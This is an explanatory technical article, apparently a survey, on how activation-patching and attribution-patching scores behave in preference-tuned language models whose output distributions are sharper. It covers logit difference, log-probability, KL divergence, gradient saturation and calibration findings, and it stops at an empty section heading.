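# Activation patching and attribution scores in preference-tuned language models: what sharper output distributions do to them

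## How patching and attribution are scored

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, copies some of its activations (internal values) into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same change with less computation.

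Activation patching and attribution both produce a score, and there are at least half a dozen ways to compute it from the same output. The choice can change which parts of the network look important. Most advice on choosing comes from experiments on models trained only to predict text, whereas the assistants people use have gone through several further rounds of training.

### Logits, probabilities and entropy

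A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it produces one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. With z_i for the logit of token i and p_i for its probability,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing, so a single logit has no fixed zero point. Differences between logits do have a meaning. The sum cancels when one takes logarithms and subtracts, which gives z_i − z_j = log p_i − log p_j. (Logarithms here are natural ones, so the unit is the nat.)

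Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is 0.69 nats for an even split between two tokens and 0.06 nats for a 99-to-1 split. Sharpening means that probability concentrates on fewer tokens and entropy falls. A probability is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that even a large change in the logits barely moves it.

Calibration is separate from sharpness. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) defines it as the match between a model's predicted confidence and the empirical probability of being correct. A model that puts 99% on its answers is sharp, but it is well calibrated only if about 99% of those answers are right.

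### Base models and tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its training text, and it continues a prompt as a web page might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and bits of calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

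The first stage of tuning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example prompts with good answers, usually counting only the answer's tokens. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of answers, one of which a human or AI judge preferred. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and train the language model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to a frozen reference copy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a check, such as whether a mathematical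 answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open family of models that went through SFT, preference tuning and RLVR in that order.

Tuned models read a prompt inside a chat template, a wrapper of special tokens that marks whose turn it is. Asked for the capital of France, a tuned model tends to begin "The capital of France is", so "Paris" comes several tokens into the reply. To score "Paris" as the next token in a patching experiment, a researcher has to write the start of the reply into the prompt. Tuning also tends to sharpen the model's output probabilities and often worsens their calibration, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) both found.

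### One patch, in both directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Attention heads move information between positions, MLP layers process each position separately, and both add their outputs to the residual stream. A last normalisation and linear map then turn the final vector into logits. One can patch any of these pieces.

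*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". The target token, whose score the researcher follows, is "Rome", and its rival, called the foil, is "Paris".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
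2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt and favours "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt again, but at one chosen place (say, the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name) the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved Colosseum value. All later layers recompute from there.
4. The researcher compares the patched output with the corrupted one. If "Rome" has gained on "Paris", the overwritten activation carried something about the landmark that the answer depends on.

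Then comes the same thing for the next layer, and the next, until the sweep covers every component of interest.

Patching clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising does the reverse. The researcher saves the Louvre activations, inserts one of them into the Colosseum run, and checks whether this weakens the "Rome" prediction. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and the two can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose a component C works only when both A and B supply it with correct input. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, and the same is true of restoring B alone, so denoising finds neither. Breaking either one breaks C, so noising finds both. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

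Patching can only find parts of the model that respond to what differs between the two prompts. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ in the landmark, so the sweep finds the parts that deal with landmarks and misses those that recognise English or expect a place name. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead find the parts that handle language. Some researchers skip the second prompt and corrupt the first by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors for its key tokens.

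### The scores

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the score depends on what is done with the logits from the three runs. In the clean run, "Rome" has a logit of 6 and "Paris" has 1. In the corrupted run these values are swapped, and in the patched run "Rome" has 4 and "Paris" has 3. The thousands of other tokens keep the same logits in all three runs. None of them is likely on its own, but their exponentials add up to e^5, about 148.

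Because the scores have different units, researchers usually convert each to a recovered fraction:

(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. In the table, t is the target, f is the foil, and P is the run's whole output distribution.

| Score | Formula | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovered fraction |
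|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p_t | 0.727 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.33 |
| Log-probability | log p_t | −0.32 | −5.32 | −1.41 | 0.78 |
| Logit | z_t | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Logit difference | z_t − z_f = log p_t − log p_f | 5 | −5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds | log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) | 0.98 | −5.31 | −1.13 | 0.67 |
| Candidate-set probability | p_t / (p_t + p_f) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.731 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ P_clean log(P_clean / P) | 0 | 3.61 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
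| Top-1 accuracy | 1 if t is the most probable token, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

So the same patch restores a third, three fifths or all of the behaviour, depending on the score. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The scores differ mainly in which tokens they compare and how they scale the result.

Logit difference compares the target with only one rival. Log-odds compares the target with all other tokens together, so it also includes the large mass of other tokens, which the patch leaves alone. Candidate-set probability renormalises over a short list of allowed answers, here two cities, but more often the option letters in a multiple-choice test. With only two candidates, it is the logit difference mapped to the range from 0 to 1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole distribution is from the clean one, in nats. It has no target, so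 helpful and harmful deviations both increase it. Top-1 accuracy, which researchers average over many prompts, changes only when the patch changes the most likely token.

### Attribution patching

A sweep needs one forward pass of the model for every activation it tests. With thousands of heads and neurons at every position of a prompt, this quickly becomes unaffordable. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the sweep with a linear estimate. If S is the score and a is the activation in question, then

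effect of the patch ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂S/∂a,

with the gradient ∂S/∂a taken on the corrupted run. One multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, element by element, and adds up the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the estimate for every activation in the model at once. For all attention heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda put the saving at about 30,000-fold.

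The formula also works in the noising direction. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradient on the clean run by the corrupted activation minus the clean one. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) do the same for edges, the connections between components. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), keeps the edges with the largest absolute estimates as the circuit.

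Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. Syed and colleagues tested it on edges in a small four-layer model completing Python documentation. The estimated effects matched the true effects of patching only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. Their method still recovered previously published circuits better overall than a slower method built on real patches, which suggests that a rough ranking is often enough. Zhang and Wang (2026) give a formula for the error in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For a change δ in the activation, the largest missing term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. They traced most of this curvature to the network downstream of the patch and little to the patched component itself. The error also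 seems to be concentrated, since *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found 80% of it in four components of GPT-2.

Kramár and colleagues showed that attribution patching overlooks components that matter when an attention weight sits on the flat part of the attention softmax, because the gradient there is close to zero. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and applying the linear estimate only after that point. The score is the last function in the chain being differentiated, so a flat region there would shrink the estimate for every component in the model.

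KL divergence has an extreme version of this problem, as Syed and colleagues pointed out. If the reference distribution comes from the unpatched run, the divergence at that run is 0, its minimum, so all the gradients and the estimates based on them are also zero. They used task-specific scores such as logit difference instead. The problem does not arise when the gradient is taken on the corrupted run with the clean run as the reference, because the divergence does not start at its minimum.

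### What work on base models advised

By 2023, research groups were scoring activation patching and corrupting prompts in different ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines how much these choices matter.

Kevin Meng and colleagues had argued, from patching with noise and scoring by probability, that GPT-style models retrieve a fact in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject (the final piece of "Colosseum", say). To test how the score affects this result, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL in windows of five adjacent layers, and scored the same patches by probability and by logit difference. For each score, they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts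 by swapping one subject for another, the ratio was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under logit difference. With Gaussian noise it was 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference, so the last subject token had the larger total only under probability. The ratios show that the two scores disagree but not which is right, because nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL stores its facts.

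A second test could be checked against earlier work, which had mapped the circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The circuit includes two attention heads that make the right answer less likely. Scoring patches by logit difference detected both heads, but scoring by probability missed one of them when the corruption exchanged the names. The corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The threshold for detection was −0.027 (two standard deviations below the mean effect), and the missed head scored −0.022. When the corruption instead replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. Scoring by probability then missed both heads,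 while logit difference still detected them.

Zhang and Nanda found the opposite distortion on arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They tried a published score that divides the change in probability by the probability in the corrupted run. The score produced a very pronounced peak, largely because the corrupted-run probability was tiny.

They recommended logit difference and advised against probability. One reason is that a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, but it would change the probability of "Mary". They also considered KL divergence reasonable.

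Heimersheim and Nanda, drawing more on experience than on a new experiment, also prefer logit difference to probability, and they give a mechanical reason. The residual stream is a sum, and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so a component can easily add 1 to a logit difference regardless of the other components, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on where the probability starts. In their example, which uses GPT-2 medium and a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 becomes a jump in probability, after which both the probability and the log-probability flatten out.

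They caution, however, that logit difference can mislead. The foil usually has a high logit in a corrupted run, so a patch that merely breaks the model will lower that logit and look like a recovery. In the invented example above, a patch that left both cities with a logit of 1 would recover half of the logit difference but less than 2% of the probability. They therefore advise computing several scores, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, checking the individual answers, and trusting logit difference most where the scores conflict. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against patches that merely break the model by counting an answer as flipped only if the two option letters together still hold at least 30% of the probability.

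Recent papers still largely follow this advice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes recovery measured on logit differences as standard and cites both guides. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several scores and chose an average logit difference, partly because the probability-based scores compressed the results into a narrow range. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports a difference of probabilities, on the grounds that raw logits can mislead when the combined probability of the candidate answers varies a lot between prompts.

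Zhang and Nanda patched only base models of at most 6 billion parameters, and they only inserted clean activations into corrupted runs. On their factual prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% and GPT-J gave it 50.1%, both close to the 50% at which a probability responds most to a change in the logits. Researchers have since applied the same scores to tuned models. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses normalised logit differences and log-probabilities on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Heimersheim and Nanda had already warned that log-probability stops tracking confidence linearly when the probability is close to 1. Neither guide includes a test of whether its ranking of the scores holds in a model that puts nearly all of its probability on one answer before patching.

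## How tuning changes the output distribution

Researchers describe tuned models as sharper, overconfident or collapsed. These words can refer to at least three different changes, which affect the logits differently.

Suppose a base model gives the tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which is an entropy of 0.90 nats. Tuning might rescale the whole distribution, as a lower sampling temperature does. Sampling at temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax, so T = 0.4 makes every logit difference 2.5 times as large. The tokens keep their ranking, but their probabilities become 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, and entropy falls to 0.47 nats.

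Tuning might instead favour a particular token because replies containing it earned more reward. Adding 4.1 to the logit of C alone gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.87. Entropy again falls to 0.47 nats, but C is now the top token, and the logit difference between A and B is still 0.69.

The chat format can also change the distribution by changing how the model phrases its answer. In the earlier example of the capital of France, "Paris" has very little probability as the tuned model's first token, even if the model's confidence in the answer is the same as before tuning. The distribution at that position looks sharp because the model strongly favors a particular way to begin its reply.

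An entropy figure can't tell these cases apart, and most published measurements are of entropy or something close to it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, an early study, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured perplexity at each stage of tuning. They started with SFT on three Pythia models and Llama-7B, using about 100,000 preference examples from Anthropic. They then tuned each SFT model separately with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in classic RLHF. They had every model continue a set of toxic prompts and computed the perplexity of its own text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it falls when a model gives its own words higher probability.

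Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a related measure, the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 4 means that the average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. They drew 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1, keeping at each step only the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Across the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuned models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. To separate the effects of the tuning stages, they also measured a public RLHF pipeline on story-writing prompts.

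| Model | Measure | No tuning | SFT | SFT, then PPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Perplexity | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Perplexity | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Perplexity | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | Perplexity | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Public RLHF pipeline | Branching factor | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

The perplexities all fall slightly. In Pythia-1.4B, the drop from 7.10 to 6.15 is only 0.14 nats per token. Li and colleagues generated the text at temperature 0.5 with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so their figures describe each model's more probable outputs more than its full distribution.

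SFT's share of the sharpening varies between models, so the last row doesn't show that SFT generally does most of it. It did in Pythia-1.4B, but in Pythia-2.8B it accounts for little more than a third of the total drop under DPO. Yang and colleagues found similar variation within OLMo 2, whose developers publish the intermediate checkpoints. SFT cut the branching factor of the 7B model by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. The training recipe and the size of the model seem to matter more than whether the stage is SFT or DPO. In the public pipeline, an iterative form of DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest outputs, preserved some of the breadth that ordinary DPO removed.

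### Opening tokens and the chat format

The gap between base and tuned models is widest at the start of the reply, where Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor fell from as much as 12 to 1.2 (from about 2.5 nats of entropy to 0.2). They gave the tuned models their official chat templates, so this gap includes the effects of both the prompt format and the changed weights.

They suspected that tuning mostly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", and that the base model would also be fairly predictable after such an opening. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write replies, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. A few assistant-style words are therefore enough to lower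 the entropy of the rest of a base model's reply. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that tuning itself works this way.

The branching factor tends to fall as a reply gets longer in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is made of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. Comparing a base model's first token with a tuned model's sixth therefore mixes the effects of tuning and position. Researchers can easily make this comparison in patching experiments, because they often write the beginning of a tuned model's reply into the prompt.

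### Reinforcement learning

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, avoided the problem of position by measuring only the first token of the reply, whose distribution depends on the prompt alone. Tomihari trained an SFT version of Pythia-2.8B for six epochs with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A separate reward model scored the answers. First-token entropy, measured over 500 prompts, fell steadily from epoch to epoch.

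Entropy fell unevenly across samples. When Tomihari split the training data by reward and ran one epoch of reinforcement learning, first-token entropy averaged 1.52 (standard deviation 0.93) for the high-reward group and 2.44 (standard deviation 1.28) for the low-reward group. Tomihari attributes the overall decline mainly to greater confidence on high-reward samples, which a single temperature applied to all samples would not easily explain.

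In the proposed mechanism, a positive reward raises the logit of the token that the model has just sampled, and the model mostly samples tokens that were already likely. The final internal vectors for different prompts also point in similar directions (their average cosine similarity was 0.61), so raising a token's logit on one prompt tends to raise it on others. The average norm of the unembedding matrix, the linear map that produces the logits, was 0.9892 both before and after GRPO, so the model didn't become sharper just by scaling that matrix up.

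RLVR can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. After training, both values had risen and the gap had narrowed.

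They then added a term α·H to the training objective, where H is the model's entropy. A positive α rewards a spread-out distribution and a negative α penalises it. Overconfidence fell at each step as α rose from −0.001 to 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and so did the loss of entropy. Because they set α themselves, this is better evidence of a link than a comparison between unrelated models would be, although it all comes from one 7B mathematics model. Their log-probabilities are also averages over whole responses, so they don't show how close the final answer token is to saturation, which a patching score would depend on.

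### Where sharpening is small or absent

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to lower entropy. GRPO normally limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability, using a threshold of 0.2 in each direction. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper threshold to 0.28, unlikely tokens that had earned reward could gain more probability, and entropy rose during training. In another run, they adjusted α automatically to keep entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, still improved and ended higher than in the run without the adjustment. So we can't assume that a model trained with RLVR is sharp, or that it had to become sharp to improve.

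Where entropy fell, it fell further on mathematics prompts, which resembled the training data, than on other prompts. Less varied training data also made entropy fall further. A patching study of a mathematics model could therefore find strong saturation on arithmetic and much less on tasks such as factual recall.

On worked solutions to science and mathematics questions, the difference between base and tuned models can be very small. Yang and colleagues measured branching factors of 1.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.31 for its instruct version, and 1.31 and 1.28 for the corresponding 70B models from Llama 3. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which sharpens every model's distribution, and left out the least likely tokens. Those tokens matter, because when Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and let the models sample from the whole vocabulary, the 70B base model lost 18.6% of its accuracy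 and the instruct model only 3.3%.

### Calibration and repair by temperature

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives a reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of text, so pretraining should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning does not push the model to make this correction, since a model that earns reward only for right answers does best by always giving its best guess.

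*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruct models were not. Among versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained with DPO was the worst calibrated. Base models were also miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering, so tuning is not the only cause of miscalibration.

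The usual reference for the probabilities of individual tokens is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The 2026 paper attributes part of this effect to the conversational format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) likewise found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's log-probabilities.

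The best evidence that tuning simply rescales the logits is a quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). An RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless was very poorly calibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. This is what one would see if RLHF had made all the logit differences about 2.5 times too large.

The calibration result doesn't prove that RLHF only rescaled the logits. A calibration curve averages over many questions, so the tuned model could give different top answers from the base model on many of them even if a temperature of 2.5 corrects its calibration overall. Establishing rescaling would require comparing the two models' logits question by question. The paper also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

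Later results support some of that caution. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, designed a method that predicts a separate temperature for every token, because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different places. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been trained further, and measured how well their confidence before reasoning separated easier mathematics problems from harder ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the original model averaged 0.594 over four benchmarks and the version trained with reinforcement learning averaged 0.320. Rescaling all the confidence values in the same way couldn't fix this, because their order would stay the same.

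Miscalibration also varies a lot between tuned models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen options an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base model was well calibrated on single wordings of a question and that its chat version was more sensitive to the choice of wording. It measured sensitivity as the share of variation in answers that came from differences between wordings. Sharpening reduces the variation among answers to any one wording, which could by itself raise this share, so the result may not reflect a separate kind of damage.

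### Confidence stated in words

A tuned model can also output a numerical confidence estimate as text, which need not match the probability it assigns to its answer tokens.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. SFT models gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while models further trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones. To find out why, the researchers added random confidence ratings to responses and scored them with reward models. When two responses differed only in their confidence rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher rating, even if the response was bad. In this case, reward favours high-number tokens regardless of how sharp the rest of the distribution is.

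Reward models can score answers differently depending on their phrasing. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with an emphatic expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Even at the maximum sampling temperature, language models still produced emphatic expressions more often than hedges.

*Just Ask for Calibration* found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence combined with a temperature correction was generally better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often with less than half the expected calibration error (ECE).

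But a temperature isn't always enough to correct calibration here either. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on a dataset of emotion ratings, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.624. Fitting one temperature lowered this to 0.351. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds, lowered it to 0.005. The constant matters because dividing log-odds by a temperature can lower a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it, even if only a quarter of the answers are right.

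### Entropy neurons and the final normalisation

Language models have an internal mechanism that works much like a temperature. GPT-2 passes its final residual vector through LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, before the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into logits. Suppose the centred vector has two perpendicular parts, r and n, and W_U reads r but ignores n. Leaving out small constants, the logits are

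z = W_U r / σ, with σ = √((|r|² + |n|²) / d),

where d is the length of the vector. A neuron that adds to n doesn't change W_U r, but it makes σ larger. If σ doubles, every logit halves, exactly as at temperature 2.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) first described and named entropy neurons, which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Increasing the activation of one of them raised the LayerNorm scale and the entropy of the output distribution while largely preserving the order of the tokens. Another neuron had the opposite effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found entropy neurons in other model families and confirmed that they act mainly through the final normalisation.

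Confidence neurons are only part of how a model sets its confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models, which disables these neurons, and the resulting models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, switching off the top three confidence neurons brought the models with and without LayerNorm to the same entropy, about 2.785. Their prediction loss still differed by about 0.06, so something else contributed to the overconfidence.

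*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models. A change in a handful of these neurons could rescale every logit, so the paper compared them in the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In the last MLP layer of each model, it took the quarter of neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. Base and tuned versions shared eight to ten of these neurons. For the shared neurons, a ratio combining weight size with evenness mostly differed between versions by less than 1% of its usual value.

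The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only the neurons' weights. Tuning could leave an entropy neuron's output weights alone and change the earlier layers so that the neuron fires less, which would shrink σ and sharpen the output. Recording the neurons' activations on identical prompts, or switching them off in both models and comparing the entropies, would test this.

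## What a sharper distribution does to each score

A component can raise the target's logit by the same amount in a base model and its tuned version but receive very different scores. Most scores also depend on how confident the model was before the patch, and tuning changes that. The derivations below are new and their numbers are invented, unless the text names a paper.

### Probability and log-probability

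Write L for the target's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In terms of logits, L = z_t − log Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over every token except the target. Adding 1 to the target's logit and leaving the others alone therefore adds exactly 1 to L, however confident the model already is. Solving for the probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and differentiating gives

dp/dL = p(1 − p) and d(log p)/dL = 1 − p.

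A small change ε in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p)ε and the log-probability by about (1 − p)ε. At p = 0.5 these factors are 0.25 and 0.5. At p = 0.99 both are about 0.01. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses the same factor p(1 − p) to explain why, in image and text classifiers, an input far from the decision boundary and one ten times farther away get practically the same score once the top probability passes 0.99.

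Suppose a patch removes 2 nats of log-odds and leaves the other tokens in the same proportions to one another.

| Log-odds | Probability | Change in log-probability | KL divergence from the unpatched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → −2 | 0.500 → 0.119 | −1.43 | 0.434 |
| 6 → 4 | 0.9975 → 0.9820 | −0.016 | 0.011 |

The patch shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both rows. But when the model starts out confident, the measured effect is about 25 times smaller in probability, 40 times smaller in KL divergence and 91 times smaller in log-probability.

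Log-probability does much better when the target starts out unlikely, because 1 − p is then close to 1. A patch that raises the log-odds from −6 to −4 adds only 0.016 to the probability but 1.98 to the log-probability. The direction of patching therefore matters. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, where the target is usually unlikely, while noising starts from the clean run, where a tuned model may be almost certain of it. A component that changes the log-odds by 2 nats in both directions would score 1.98 by denoising from −6 and 0.016 by noising from 6. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for evidence that the component is sufficient but not necessary.

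### KL divergence

Let P be the output distribution before a patch and Q the distribution after it, and let the patch add δ_i to the logit of token i. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P‖Q) = log Σ p_i exp(δ_i) − Σ p_i δ_i ≈ ½ Var_P(δ),

where Var_P(δ) is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under P. The approximation holds for small changes. If only the target's logit moves, by ε, the variance is p(1 − p)ε², so KL divergence loses sensitivity near certainty by the same factor as probability.

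The square also means that components' separate scores don't sum to their score when patched together. Starting from log-odds of 0, a component that removes 1 nat scores 0.120, but two such components patched together score 0.434, which is 3.6 times as much.

These problems arise close to the reference distribution. In denoising, the reference is usually the clean run, and the patched run starts far from it. If the clean run is nearly certain of the target, the divergence is close to the negative log-probability of the target in the patched run, −log p_t. With a clean run at log-odds 6, a patch that moves the corrupted run from −6 to −4 lowers the divergence from 5.97 to 3.99, which is close to the 2 nats the patch added to the log-odds. KL divergence can therefore work well for denoising a sharp model even when it works badly for noising the same model.

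### Gradients in a saturated model

Attribution patching is more vulnerable to saturation than activation patching because it estimates the whole effect from the gradient at one point. Suppose the target's log-odds rise linearly from −6 to 6 as the activations move from their corrupted to their clean values. The table compares the true change in each score with the estimates from the gradient at each end.

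| Score | True change | Estimate from the corrupted run's gradient | Estimate from the clean run's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.995 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Log-probability | 6.00 | 11.97 | 0.030 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | −5.97 | −11.94 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Only log-odds gives the right answer from both ends, and even log-odds would have some error in a real network, where the path also bends. Syed and colleagues pointed out the zero for KL divergence, which follows from the quadratic formula.

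Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed EAP-IG, a variant of edge attribution patching (EAP) that uses integrated gradients to avoid the zero gradient. It runs the model on several blends of the corrupted and clean input embeddings, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the change in activation. The blended inputs give outputs that differ from the clean one, so the gradient of the KL divergence is no longer zero.

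Hanna and colleagues found five blends enough for GPT-2 small, but a sharper model may need more. On the straight path above, five evenly spaced blends give an estimate of 0.984 for a true change in probability of 0.995. If tuning makes the log-odds run from −15 to 15 instead, the true change is almost 1, but the same five blends give only 0.54, because most of them fall where the probability barely changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used 200 steps for their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments.

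Some results from GPT-2 small fit this account. Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit was faithful, meaning that the model still did the task when every edge outside the circuit carried its corrupted value. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. The gap between EAP and EAP-IG was large on this task and on one about naming a word's category, both of which used a difference of probabilities as the score. However, the gap was also at least 0.2 on a task about capital cities that used logit difference. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score.

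### Averages, thresholds and rounding

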